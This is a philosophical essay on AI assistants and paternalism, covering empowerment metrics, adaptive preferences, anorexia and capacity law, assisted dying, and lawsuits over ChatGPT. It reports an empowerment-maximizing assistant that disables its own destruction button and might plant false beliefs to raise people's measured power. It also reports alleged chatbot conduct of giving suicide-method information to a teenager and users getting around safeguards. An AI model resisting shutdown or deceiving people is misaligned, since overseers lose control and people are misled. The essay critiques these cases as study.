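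In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an ordinary model limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The experiments used only competitive programming problems, so the method may work less well on everyday code. It also isn't designed for learners. The bookkeeper may need to practice the lines that a model can easily predict. Sturgeon and colleagues connect empowerment with learning, because what people learn helps them shape their future.

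Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals instead of states. They define a person's power as:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, reduced somewhat for delay. The sum covers every goal they might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. With the suggested value of 2, and ignoring delay, four goals with a 0.5 chance of success each add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1. That gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as a single certain goal.

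An assistant that maximizes this kind of power is less likely to stand in the violinist's way. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time gives an order that the assistant can't undo. The assistant asks for confirmation once and then obeys, because she couldn't reach the goal at all if it never carried out her orders. But this assistant considers only her current power, and one that also valued her power next year would have more reason to stall.

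Heitzig and Potham also expect their assistant to oppose the goal of getting rid of it permanently. In most versions of another example, it lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people who rely on it would permanently lose power.

The case for counting goals comes from Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They describe an assistant that can give a person control of either of two things:

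- A board of seven switches that do nothing useful. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- Controls that reach any of the four goals the person might have. The person can reach one of them at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment picks the switches, which leaves the person unable to reach any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that adding switches or steps can widen the gap without limit. They conclude that only a measure of whether people can attain their goals can guarantee that people keep that ability.

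### Someone has to list the options

Counting goals solves the problem of the useless switches only if the list of goals leaves out flipping switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers depend on the list, and that a robot maximizing this kind of power can exploit the choice of goals.

In the violinist's case, what the assistant does depends on how its designers describe the outcomes. Suppose her eight orchestras are in four cities. If the designers record only the city, she has 2 bits instead of 3. If they look five years ahead and record what music she could play and whom she could work with, signing might open up 32 outcomes, while holding out would leave her with eight. The same assistant would then push her to sign, because signing would give her 5 bits and holding out only 3. None of these descriptions is false, and the mathematics provides no basis for choosing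 between them.

Treating all the listed goals equally is also a value judgment. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom makes a person's power depend on how attainable their goals are, regardless of which goals they are. Being able to play Brahms in Leipzig then counts exactly as much as being able to stand on a certain paving stone. Hardly anyone values their own goals that way, but giving Brahms more weight would mean ranking the person's goals, which the method was supposed to avoid. A designer could also favor Leipzig without ranking anything, by listing each seat in the orchestra's violin section as a separate goal.

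Designers also have to decide whose options count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that helped one person while a bystander shared the same space. Helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a later version that puts the upper figure at 56%. Heitzig and Potham deal with this by giving extra protection to people with little power. At one setting of their formula, no gain to three other people who each have one bit of power can make up for taking away one person's last bit. That may well be fair, but choosing the setting requires a view of what is fair, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such settings are normative.

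### When a false belief makes someone more powerful

If an assistant calculates the violinist's power from what she *thinks* she can do, it can raise the result by telling her that an unbreakable contract has an exit clause. Calculating from what she can actually do removes that incentive, but not every reason to mislead people, because what they can achieve depends partly on what they expect of each other.

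Heitzig and Potham accept that their assistant might give people false beliefs about each other's behavior if people could achieve less knowing the truth. In a village where each household will help repair the flood wall only if it expects the others to, an assistant could get the wall built by telling every household that the rest had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others and what the assistant's own model predicts. That would discourage the lie, but someone would have to decide how much power, measured in bits, people should give up for the sake of honesty.

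### Children, careers and vows

Myers and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. A family that has a child has far fewer choices about where to go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that makes it harder for people to have children.

A defender could reply that commitments also open up options. Nobody can be an experienced surgeon at 45 without giving up other careers at 25, or reach thirty years of marriage without staying with one spouse. An assistant that looked far enough ahead and had a detailed enough description of people's lives would count these as options the person had gained.

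This is a good reply for careers and probably for most marriages, but it is less convincing for a nun who takes perpetual vows. She wants to close her other options, and a vow she could drop at any time would be worth less to her. Her vow doesn't increase her options even in the long run.

The method also leaves out what people say they want. The assistant might overrule the psychiatric patients who asked doctors to do so, since people can lose their savings and their marriages because of mania. But it would be acting on its own forecast of their options, and it would make the same decision for a patient who had calmly asked never to be overruled.

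### Putting the person's goals back in

Du and colleagues concluded that future assistants should combine empowerment with inferred goals. Their copilot already did this in part, because it earned a reward for landing at the right site, though it couldn't see where that was, plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and chose 0.001, which worked best with simulated pilots. They could find a good weight because they knew that everyone playing wanted to land, but nobody has a comparable test for the violinist.

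Heitzig and Potham suggest a more flexible mixture, in which the assistant starts ignorant of a person's goals and gradually gives more weight to the ones she seems to have. If it gives each orchestra a weight of 1/8, signing with Leipzig reduces the total weight of the goals she can reach from 1 to 1/8, a loss of 3 bits. Suppose she then says she wants Leipzig, and the assistant becomes 93% sure she does, leaving 1% for each of the others. Signing now reduces the total only from 1 to 0.93, a loss of about 0.1 bits. Even a mild preference for reaching goals sooner could outweigh that loss.

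That seems much more sensible, but the result depends on how quickly the assistant believes her. If it learns slowly, it will keep protecting seven jobs she doesn't want, but if it learns quickly, it will help her sign because of one good evening in Leipzig. Lang's adviser faced the same choice between keeping a user's old values and accepting whatever she says now, but here the designers make that choice in advance when they set the learning rate.

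### Keeping the ability to choose again

An assistant can't be neutral between goals, because somebody has to decide which outcomes count as different, how much each matters, how far ahead to look and whose options to include. This does little harm when nearly everyone would make the same decisions, as when the assistant moves a heavy block out of someone's way or finishes a predictable line of code. It matters much more when the options are jobs, marriages or religious vows.

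A narrower and more defensible aim is to try to ensure that the violinist can change her mind later and act on it, rather than to keep as many options open as possible. The assistant would help her sign with Leipzig and point out the notice period, because she needs a way to leave but doesn't need seven other offers.

This approach isn't neutral either, since it assumes that the ability to revise one's aims is worth protecting. But it doesn't require a list of every goal she might have, or a formula for weighing her options against her wishes. People with very different goals could accept it, because most of them expect to be wrong about something.

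Empowerment doesn't measure this ability. If the assistant persuades the violinist never to think about any orchestra except Leipzig, all eight offers are still open, so her empowerment is still 3 bits. Her effective empowerment would fall to zero because her choice would be completely predictable, but the same would happen if she had settled on Leipzig after a month of careful thought. An assistant could even raise her effective empowerment by making her waver. To tell whether she has closed her mind or thought her decision through, the assistant would have to consider how she reached the decision and whether new information could still change it.

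Some people have good reasons to do things they can't undo, such as having a child. Because the step is permanent, the assistant has reason to check once that they understand this, and then to help. It has much stronger grounds to refuse when someone asks to lose the ability to reconsider at all, like the runner who wanted to be unable even to think about quitting. For example, an assistant could help a novice prepare for perpetual vows but refuse to make her incapable of doubting them.

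## Women who accept their own subordination

An assistant that protects people's ability to reconsider can do little for someone who is able to reconsider but sees no reason to. Suppose a woman in a farming village serves dinner to her husband, then to her sons, and eats what is left, which is often very little. A health worker has told her that she is anemic and explained why, and she understood. Nobody threatens her. She says that a good wife eats last and lets her husband decide things, and she asks the assistant how she could manage on even less so that her sons can have more.

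She is an adult who is thinking clearly and has the facts, so Feinberg's soft paternalism gives the health worker no reason to interfere. Most people will still feel that something is wrong. Philosophers and development workers have argued for decades about whether the problem is her preference, how she acquired it, or only the conditions in her village.

### The deferential wife

In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill imagines a wife who is "utterly devoted to serving her husband." She follows his wishes about which clothes to buy, whom to have to dinner and when to have sex. She moves willingly when he can get a better job in another city, and gives her own friendships no weight. She rarely forms interests or ideals of her own, ranks any she does form below his, and is happy with this arrangement.

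Hill thinks the wife is servile because she either doesn't understand that she has the same moral standing as her husband or doesn't take it seriously enough. Her consent therefore carries less weight than it seems to. A woman who doesn't realize that she has an equal say in where the family lives hasn't given up that say by moving. But Hill's objection is to the wife's attitude toward her own rights, and it has little to do with how well her life is going. If the woman in the village were still anemic but said that she knew she could demand a fair share and preferred not to, Hill would have much less to object to.

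### Sour grapes and small mercies

The social theorist Jon Elster studied how such preferences form and introduced the term *adaptive preference*, using the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. As the philosopher Martha Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* (2000), Elster distrusts these preferences because they form without the person's control or awareness. He excludes deliberate changes to one's own character, so the runner who asked a coach for new habits was not adapting in his sense. He also offers a test: if people want to do something and are free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want.

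That test is hard to apply in the village. The woman is free to take a second helping tonight because nobody would stop her, but she may not be free to take one every night and keep her neighbors' respect.

Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too much. Children stop wanting to fly like birds. She herself once hoped to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people with such hopes adjust them to what they can do. Elster's account condemns these changes too, though people are probably better off for them. It also misses people who never wanted what they lack, such as a woman who has learned from birth to expect less. For Nussbaum, giving up food differs from giving up opera because people have a right to food, and a description of how a preference formed can't show whether such a right exists.

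The economist Amartya Sen was more interested in how adaptation affects measures of well-being. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes him as writing that someone hungry, homeless and ill can still score high on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies." His best-known evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent," compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India tended to be worse fed and less healthy. The survey recorded only what people said, and some widows may have seen no point in complaining to a stranger. Either way, using the answers to allocate medical care would have favored the widowers.

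Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government program arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government, demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They had become more discontented, so a planner who measured success by satisfaction might have judged the program a failure.

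Nussbaum starts from a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and uses people's desires as supporting evidence. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, would not choose to go back to their old way of life. She rejects both the extreme of ignoring what people want and the extreme of treating every existing preference as equally good evidence for policy, which would mean that women who don't ask for clean water don't need it.

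That evidence calls for caution, because the program changed the standards by which the women now judge it, as Alice's assistant changed hers. But the program did this by teaching them true things about water and flies, and there are signs besides their approval that clean water was good for them. Nussbaum is also writing about what governments should guarantee, and she wants them to secure the capability and let people decide whether to use it. Her argument therefore supports making sure the woman in the village can eat properly, but not making her eat.

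### Why Khader judges the preference by flourishing

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (a 2015 article on the capability approach) reports a common worry about this kind of argument: calling people's strongly held preferences unreliable impugns their rationality. The philosopher Serene Khader set out to avoid that insult in her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of the book, she calls a preference inappropriately adaptive when it meets three conditions:

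- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- It formed under conditions that are bad for basic flourishing.
- The person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and by living in better conditions.

The woman who eats last meets the first condition, since she is anemic. She probably meets the second, if a wife's standing in her village depends on self-denial. The health worker can't predict whether she meets the third without knowing her. The third condition matters because it separates her from someone who fasts for religious reasons and would do the same in a rich and equal society.

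*Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) challenges an assumption behind this sort of prediction, that people naturally move toward flourishing when nothing stops them. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still preferred subordination after receiving small loans. Their continued preference is weak evidence against Khader, though, because a woman with a loan may still live among people who respect her only if she defers.

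Khader drops Elster's claim that adaptive preferences are irrational and unconscious. The woman may have thought very carefully about dinner. For several reasons, Khader also refuses to say that a person with an adaptive preference lacks autonomy.

Upbringing shapes everyone's preferences, so it can't be what makes these women's preferences defective. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader compares a girl who has absorbed the idea that women shouldn't earn money with a boy who has absorbed the idea that he should. Something is wrong with the girl's belief, but it would be strange to say that only she lacks autonomy.

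Some feminist philosophers instead count decent social conditions as part of autonomy itself. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, discusses an example from Marina Oshana in which two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through identical reasoning, but one lives in a society she could not leave. On views like Oshana's, that woman is less autonomous. Khader replies that autonomy normally protects people from others who want to run their lives, so the woman with fewer options would also have less protection. A helper would also have little cause to ask about her reasons if they weren't really her own.

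The review objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about what it would be harmful to say. Khader defends this way of arguing in a later article. She argues that philosophers use "autonomy" as a technical term with a purpose, and that a definition that exposes oppressed people to more interference serves that purpose badly. This is a good argument about how to use the word, but it can't show that any particular woman's preference is her own. If someone had brainwashed the woman in the village, that would still be true even if saying so had bad effects. But nothing in her case suggests brainwashing except that she wants something most readers of philosophy would not.

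So Khader bases the judgment on flourishing, which makes her a perfectionist, someone who holds that certain ways of living are better for people whether or not they prefer them. She deliberately keeps her idea of flourishing vague and minimal. Practitioners are supposed to fill it in by discussing with the people concerned what a good life would be for them and what stands in its way.

### A girl who accepts an early marriage

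One of Khader's examples shows why the discussion has to come first. A teenage girl accepts the husband her parents have proposed. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some economic security. She may dream of a career but have worked out that she can't create jobs for women by herself, and that refusing to marry would leave her much worse off and change nothing.

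An official who assumes that the girl's ambitions are too low might pay for classes to raise girls' aspirations, which would not change the job market. Another might bar girls who leave school from microcredit, and so punish her for being poor. A third might forbid the marriage, and take away what could be her only way out of poverty. Keeping her in school would be even worse if she is leaving because of violence there. These officials all want to end early marriage, as Khader does, but they make the mistake of acting before they find out why this girl agreed to it.

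By Khader's definition, the girl may not have an inappropriately adaptive preference, because she would rather have the career. She has judged correctly which of her options is least bad, so a helper should improve those options. Khader thinks removing the option of early marriage may make sense only if a realistic alternative replaces it and the girl recognizes that alternative as better.

### Bargaining within bad options

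Uma Narayan (2002) argues in *Minds of Their Own* that outsiders have two opposite misconceptions of women who accept their own subordination. They imagine such a woman as either a "prisoner of patriarchy", who complies only because others force her, or a "dupe of patriarchy", who believes in every custom that holds her back.

The Pirzada women Khader discusses, who veil and live in seclusion in India, are neither. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in the heat and trip into drains, and joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their schooling, and call themselves "frogs in a well." But many would feel exposed without the veil, and it lets a woman go out in her old housework clothes, or slip off to the cinema and pass her husband in the street without his recognizing her. Khader adds that some of these families depend on income from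 a shrine, which relies on the women's visible purity.

Narayan describes such choices as bundles that the women can't separate, with some parts they want and others they dislike. The same may be true of the woman who eats last. By accepting a small portion, she might gain her mother-in-law's goodwill, a say in her daughter's schooling or peace at home. A visitor who notices only how little she eats will miss these benefits.

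Narayan concludes that the state should respect the choice of any adult who has no serious impairment and is not under outright coercion, even if only one option was bearable. She opposes laws that force women to unveil, and asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear makeup and making them scrub their faces. She supports education, jobs and legal protection, which give women more bargaining power.

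Khader accepts most of this and builds it into her theory as a list of mistakes to avoid. A helper may assume that what a person chooses among bad options is what she would want if she had better ones, mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for a lack of it, or overlook that a person was forced to trade one part of a good life for another. Khader's example of such a trade is a woman who risks HIV because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband, and she could then lose her income and physical safety. She values her health, but has chosen to risk it rather than risk losing the other two.

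But bargaining doesn't explain every case. A woman might take the scraps because she feels that meat is wasted on her, even when there is plenty of food, her husband doesn't care who eats first, and nobody would think less of her for eating better. She gains nothing by it. Khader's theory explains what is wrong here, while Narayan's account of bundles doesn't. Khader adds that people rarely undervalue themselves in everything. A woman who won't eat properly may fight hard for medicine when she is ill, which gives a helper somewhere to start.

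The review asks why Khader calls a preference adaptive when the person is choosing sensibly under bad conditions. This objection seems right, and the label would be more useful if it covered only preferences that bargaining doesn't explain. Khader admits that some people still won't prefer flourishing after talking it through, and that they are difficult cases for her. The review suggests pointing out that these people harm others by reinforcing oppression. For example, the woman's daughter may be learning to eat last. But that argument is no longer about the woman's own good, and Khader's later article warns against making the victims of oppression responsible for ending it.

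### Can she be wrong about her own good?

The argument so far has assumed that something a person freely chooses can be bad for her. One could object that her own aims determine what is good for her. In *Respect for autonomy* (2016), the psychiatrist Brent Kious calls this view the agent-constitution of the good. It implies that if an autonomous woman with diabetes decides not to take insulin, insulin is not in her best interest.

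Kious argues that the view is false, and that autonomous people can be mistaken about what is good for them even when it seems to depend only on their aims. He thinks the view looks true because, when a private decision mainly affects the person making it, we usually fail to notice the limits on what can be good for that person.

Ordinary deliberation supports him. When the diabetic lies awake wondering whether to take insulin, she is trying to find out what would be best for her. If her decision settled that, she could not get it wrong, and a friend who called her refusal a mistake would have misunderstood what a person's good is. A defender could more plausibly say that her good depends on her aims as a whole. She wants to see her grandchildren grow up, so refusing insulin is a mistake by her own standards. But a defender who says this has already conceded that autonomous people can be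 wrong. A rarer patient might have aims that all fit with refusing, and whether she is mistaken depends on which theory of well-being is correct.

Even if the diabetic is mistaken, Kious doesn't think it appropriate to force treatment on her. A right to make one's own decisions would be worth very little if it covered only the correct ones, and the person who wants to overrule her may be the one who is wrong. Forced treatment would also harm her, since someone would have to inject her against her will for the rest of her life. Arneson's exception doesn't apply here because it permits only slight interference, even when the stakes are grave.

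The woman in the village has the same protection, and forcing her to eat would be especially perverse. Someone would have to supervise her meals in a house where she already defers to her husband about everything else. Khader notes that paternalism can subject oppressed people even further to the will of others and spread the idea that they are poor judges of their own interests.

### What the health worker may do

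The health worker can believe that the woman's decision is bad for her and still leave it to her. *Adding options and information* takes the least justification. Iron tablets, a meal at the clinic or a group where women discuss their health would all make it easier for her to eat well, and she can ignore any of them. The health worker needs some view of what is good for people to choose what to offer, but people with very different aims share that view, and it doesn't require judging her marriage. The health worker should ask her first, because new options can do harm. Khader discusses women whose husbands became more violent after the women began to earn money.

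*Questioning* her may need no outside standard. The health worker can point out that if she faints, nobody will look after the boys, and can ask whether she would want her daughter to eat this way. Both appeal to what she already cares about. Telling her that she deserves as much food as her husband relies on a view of the good, or at least of equality. The health worker may say so, because the woman is free to reject it, but the harm in pressing the point depends on what she would have to give up. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) separates beliefs, choices, desires and values. If she thinks women need less iron than men, the health worker can correct her with a leaflet. If eating last is part of what makes her life meaningful to her, trying to change that may leave her in conflict with herself and less able to act. Some values are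 so sacred to people that even being willing to debate them feels like a betrayal. If she says she doesn't want to discuss it, the health worker should stop.

The health worker may also *decline to take part*, and should not teach an anemic woman to live on less food. If starving herself would defeat the woman's own aim of caring for her sons, that is reason enough to refuse. If she has considered this and still wants to go ahead, the refusal rests on a view of the good that she doesn't share, though only the modest view that people need enough to eat. Refusing leaves her as free as before. The health worker should refuse only that request. Withholding the iron tablets until she eats properly would use her illness to pressure her, and she might go without both the tablets and enough food.

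Her wish to let her husband decide things is different. If he chooses the guests and the furniture and she is content with that, the health worker has no good reason to oppose it, however odd it seems. But suppose she asked a counselor to help her become someone who could never again want anything her husband didn't want. The counselor could refuse without taking a view on how married people should live, because the woman is asking to lose the ability to change her mind. The counselor could still help her with an argument about money, or with telling her husband that she is hungry.

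## Goals that may come from illness: self-starvation and the wish to die

The health worker could refuse to help an anemic woman eat less without supposing that her goal came from an illness. Other goals are harder to judge because they may be symptoms of an illness, and a helper often can't tell whether they are.

Losing weight is a neutral goal for most people, and doctors recommend it to many of them. If a woman asks an AI assistant for a meal plan to lose weight before her sister's wedding, the assistant should write one. But suppose she mentioned a month ago that she had just spent the winter in hospital with anorexia nervosa, a potentially fatal illness in which people dangerously restrict their food, usually because they are terrified of gaining weight. The same meal plan could put her life at risk, and she may know that.

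### Patients who understand the danger

The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed young women with anorexia to find out what might affect their competence to refuse treatment. They also gave the women the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that doctors use to check whether patients can understand a treatment, see how it applies to them, reason about it and state a choice. The patients generally did well on it, but the researchers' own interviews revealed problems that it doesn't measure. Some patients had difficulty processing their thoughts. Others said that what mattered to them had changed, and put being thin above staying alive.

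*Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, which discusses consent to research on an experimental brain treatment, draws on studies like these to list several ways anorexia can impair competence. A patient may feel that the illness is part of who she is, or may adopt its values. She may want to recover but be unable to choose recovery, or choose it but be unable to follow through.

Some patients are also wrong about their own bodies. The Prindle Institute discusses an interviewee who thought that only very thin people die of anorexia, and that she was too fat to be at risk. She was mistaken about a fact, so Feinberg's soft paternalism covers her as easily as it covers Mr. Roe when he denies that the drug is harmful. *First, do no harm* similarly warns that patients can often recite the risks of refusing treatment without appreciating that the risks apply to them. It is much harder to say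 whether soft paternalism covers a woman who knows that she is thin and could die, but would still rather be thin.

*Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it. They generally thought compulsory treatment was right when a patient's life was in danger. How much they felt coerced depended more on their relationships with parents and staff than on how much freedom they had lost. This gives some support to compulsory life-saving treatment, though the sample was small and could not include anyone who had died or refused to talk to researchers.

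*Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* also lists later gratitude among the arguments for treating young people against their will. As in Alice's case, a patient's gratitude is weak evidence if the treatment simply replaced one set of values with another. It seems to be stronger evidence if starvation had clouded her thinking and food cleared it.

### Can a value be a symptom?

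Tan and her colleagues suggested that some patients refuse treatment because of *pathological values*, which come from a mental disorder. They argued that if the illness leads a patient to value thinness above life, a refusal based on that ranking may not really be her own. Standard tests would miss the problem, since a patient can reason correctly from a value she would not hold if she were well.

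*A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* sets out this view and the main complaint against it, that its reasoning can be circular. A doctor concludes that a patient lacks capacity because she values thinness above her life. Asked why that isn't simply her choice, the doctor answers that she has anorexia. But her thinking about weight is part of the reason for the diagnosis, so nothing she said in defense of her refusal could count in her favor.

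*The ability to value* argues that calling a preference for thinness pathological because of its content breaks the principle of value neutrality, under which clinicians don't decide which values are correct. Doctors let people refuse treatment for religious reasons the doctors find absurd. They also let ballet dancers and jockeys keep their weight low for their careers.

Neither the content of a value nor its origin can fully explain why it is a problem. Someone who gives up a banking career after a severe depression may hold their new values because of the illness, yet few people would call those values fake. Khader made a similar point about upbringing.

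It seems more promising to ask how the value affects a person's other aims. *The ability to value* notes that many patients care enormously about being thin but also don't want to die or suffer the physical effects of starvation. Most people facing a hard decision have conflicting values too, so the patient's difficulty may be that she can't act on her other values, however much she cares about them. If she wants to go to university in the autumn, wants to live, and still can't eat breakfast, a helper can call the self-starvation counterproductive by her own standards, without judging how much anyone should care about being thin.

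This won't settle every case. Patients in a Dutch study described below were 27 on average and had been ill for nearly nine years, so a typical patient fell ill at about 18. Doctors can usually look at what a woman with bipolar disorder valued as an adult between episodes, but someone who has had anorexia since she was a teenager may have no earlier adult values to recover. After fifteen years, her other aims may also have narrowed to fit the illness.

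### What English law asks

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions for people who cannot make them. Everyone starts with a presumption of capacity, and others must give a person practical help with a decision before treating them as unable to make it. An unwise decision does not by itself prove incapacity. To show that a patient lacks capacity, a doctor has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that she cannot do at least one of four things:

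- understand the relevant information
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate a decision

The doctor must also show that the inability results from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a patient may be able to manage her money but not to decide about food.

The third ability, weighing information, causes most of the difficulty in assessing capacity in anorexia. A patient who can explain exactly what starvation will do to her clearly understands the information, but she may not have weighed it. A doctor who infers from her refusal to eat that she has not is treating an unwise decision as proof of incapacity. But if the doctor disregards the refusal, there may be little other evidence, because the illness may not show itself in any other way.

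English judges have dealt with this mainly in terms of control. *Problems of Control* traces the idea through several cases. In one, the court held that a patient had an "addictive illness" that created a compulsion to refuse treatment. In another, it found that a woman's obsessive fear of gaining weight "overpowers all other thoughts." The Act's Code of Practice takes the same approach, using anorexia as an example of how a person can understand the consequences of not eating and still be unable to act on that understanding.

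If judges look for a loss of control, they don't have to decide whether thinness is worth dying for. But a compulsion and a very strong preference can look alike from the outside. The best evidence probably comes from the patient herself. *Problems of Control* reports that participants in Tan's studies had great difficulty eating or accepting treatment even when they wanted to. A loss of control is harder to see in someone who has never wanted to eat more.

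Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity* summarizes a 2023 judgment about a woman the court called Beatrice. She was intelligent and clearly understood that she would die if she kept eating so little, yet the judge concluded that anorexia had made her unable to decide about food and fluids. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes an observer who was struck by how eloquently another patient, Pam, had put her case, and who wondered whether *any* patient with anorexia could be found to have capacity. The article replies that the illness interferes with thinking about food and weight but leaves other thinking relatively intact, so a patient's eloquence is a poor guide to whether she can make decisions about eating.

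Clinicians find that some patients with anorexia have the capacity to make decisions about treatment. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 women by Elzakkers and colleagues. Clinicians judged that 46 of them had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity, and the MacCAT-T gave a similar split of 43 to 25. Critics say that both methods can miss a change in values, so their agreement gives only limited reassurance. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that every patient lacks capacity.

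Doctors also disagree with one another. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) gave the same case description to doctors who treat eating disorders in three countries. In Japan, 23% thought patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions, compared with 32% in the UK and 35% in the US. Those who thought so put more emphasis on pathological values. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of the psychiatrists surveyed agreed that refusing treatment reflects the illness and not fully the patient's true wishes. Most (69%) thought that people with mild anorexia were choosing their behavior, while 59% thought that people with severe anorexia were not.

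If a patient lacks capacity, a court must still decide what is in her best interests. English judges authorized forced feeding for one woman in 2012 but declined to authorize it for several others because it seemed likely to cause great distress and unlikely to work. Cave and Tan examine how the law has resolved these disputes for people with severe and long-lasting anorexia. Doctors can also treat some patients under the Mental Health Act 1983, which permits compulsory treatment of a mental disorder even when the patient has capacity.

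All these rules exist because doctors may want to tube-feed someone who refuses it. An assistant that won't write a meal plan isn't forcing anything on the woman, so it doesn't need to show that she lacks capacity, which it couldn't do through a chat anyway. She has told it that she was recently in hospital with an illness in which losing weight can be fatal. That is reason enough not to help her lose more, whether her wish is a symptom or a considered choice.

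### Assisted dying and mental illness

People also tell doctors, and now chatbots, that they want to die. The wish often comes in a crisis that passes, and most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. (Anyone having such thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.) A few countries nevertheless allow doctors to help some patients die, after a long process designed to find out whether the wish is settled and why the patient has it.

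To receive medical assistance in dying (MAID) in Canada, a person must have a grievous and irremediable medical condition, be suffering intolerably and be able to make decisions about their own health. Two independent assessors must confirm that the person meets these requirements (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*). The Department of Justice Canada describes a second, stricter set of safeguards for people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, including an assessment period of at least 90 days and a discussion of other ways to relieve the suffering.

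Canada has never let people qualify for medical assistance in dying on the basis of mental illness alone. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) explains that Parliament kept this exclusion when it widened the law in 2021 but set it to expire in March 2023, then postponed the expiry twice, most recently to March 2027. Bill C-41, which the government introduced in October 2026 and which is not yet law, would remove the expiry date. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that members of Parliament voted 225 to 89 in November to send the bill to committee.

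The main argument for the exclusion is that doctors often can't tell whether a mental illness is irremediable. People recover from depression after years of failed treatment, and *A lived experience response* emphasizes the "enduring hope" of people with anorexia. Magennis and Carlson (2026), in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion*, object that a temporary exclusion is becoming permanent, as some people with mental illness had feared. Critics of the exclusion have a reasonable objection, because it applies by diagnosis, without any assessment of the individual patient. Someone with thirty years of severe illness, full capacity and no treatment left to try is excluded along with someone in the first month of a depression.

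Anorexia fits this scheme badly, since it is a mental illness that damages the body. Bill C-41 would also bar a person with both a physical and a mental illness from using the mental one to meet any part of the definition. It isn't obvious how an assessor would classify a heart weakened by years of starvation.

The Netherlands makes no such exclusion. Under a law that took effect in 2002, a doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, that the patient's suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement (the same standard as in the dementia case), and that doctor and patient have found no reasonable alternative. An independent doctor must see the patient, and for psychiatric patients the doctor should also consult an independent psychiatrist. The Dutch review committees received 9,958 reports of euthanasia in 2024, 219 of them (about 2%) for suffering from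 psychiatric disorders. Doctors turn down most psychiatric requests. At the country's specialist euthanasia center, roughly one in ten led to euthanasia between 2012 and 2018.

The two countries disagree about mental illness, but neither treats a stated wish to die as enough. In Canada, a healthy adult with full capacity who is tired of life doesn't qualify, however clearly they ask. Both countries require someone other than the patient to confirm that the suffering meets a legal standard. Lawmakers also built in delay. A wish that lasts for months, through conversations with several doctors about alternatives, is much better evidence of what someone wants than the same wish stated once in the middle of the night.

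A chatbot can't examine anyone or call in a colleague, and it often doesn't know who is typing. So a person can believe firmly in a right to assisted dying and still think that no chatbot should help anyone to die.

### The suits against OpenAI

Several families say that ChatGPT did something close to that. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a filing that November, it argued that he had been at risk for years, that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help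 more than 100 times.

These are claims by opposing sides in a lawsuit, and suicide rarely has a single cause. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot could recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give harmful answers in between. The number of recommendations therefore wouldn't show that it was safe. On the day the family sued, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

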